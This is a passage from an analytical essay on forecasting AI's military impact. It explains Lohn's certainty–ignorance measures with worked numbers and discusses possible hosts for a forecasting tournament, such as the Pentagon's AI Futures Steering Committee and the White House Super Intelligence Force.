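Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: *C*, the certainty that the event will happen; *N*, the certainty that it won't; and *I*, ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). For the die, *C*, *N* and *I* are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

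Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability, and they can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Lohn notes that FRI's two groups in 2023, whose forecasts of catastrophe differed 250-fold, could have had the same Belief of 0.0005. Sceptics at (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) would give a probability of 0.1%, while concerned people at (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) would give 25%. He doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

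The invented analyst and researcher could be in the same position.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 10% | 46% |
| Researcher | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 60% | 96% |

With these numbers, both see the same weak evidence for a decisive shift but disagree about the evidence against it, such as procurement delays and enemy countermeasures. Organisers who knew this would look for cruxes about barriers and spend less time on what AI can do.

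One problem with the method is that small changes in certainty have large effects when ignorance is high. If the concerned group's certainty of catastrophe rose by a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.0005 to 0.0015, its probability would double from 25% to 50%. Another problem is that experts' views are difficult to combine. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each view is ignorance, but 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn accepts that people may be less accurate with these measures because they have had less practice, but says he values clearer communication more than accuracy.

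Lohn's measures are numerical too, so forecasters' usual reply that words such as "plausible" are too vague is only a partial answer. The stronger reply is that the Brier score needs a single number, and events could hardly contradict a researcher who reports only a range from 6% to 96%. Participants can also state their uncertainty alongside a probability, as those in the 2025 workshop did when they gave a 34% forecast with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

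The two approaches can be combined. Lohn himself recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the event and against it. A tournament would score the probabilities and use the other answers to help explain the disagreement.

### Who might host it

FRI's public work on national security consists mainly of studies such as the one on nuclear war and the practitioner survey with IST. FRI says it has also advised senior American national-security decision-makers, but it keeps the details confidential. It would know how to run a tournament, but a government sponsor or a partner would have to provide access to defence analysts and secret information.

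The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is the nearest thing to an official host for such a tournament. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to create it by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Under the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could lead to AGI. It must also assess how adversaries might use them and how advanced AI would affect commanders. A tournament could supply evidence on all of these.

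The law doesn't call for probabilities, scored forecasts or outside critics, and every listed member of the committee comes from the Pentagon or its innovation centres. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. It must send Congress a report, with a public unclassified part, by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. All four candidate cruxes would still be unresolved then, so another body would have to keep the records and score the forecasts.

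The White House's Super Intelligence Force, created in October 2026, is another possibility. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. At its first meeting it chose to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House's account of that meeting doesn't mention the military balance.

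An independent organisation with an official sponsor would fit the task better than either body. IARPA set a precedent when it paid outside teams to compete and kept score itself. IST has shown that former officials will answer long surveys about AI, and FRI has experience running the exchanges. The sponsor would mainly contribute several years of funding, a few judges with security clearances and a list of decisions that depend on the answers. Karger told the Harvard audience that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about. In this dispute, one such question might be whether to keep buying a submarine that will enter service in the 2030s.
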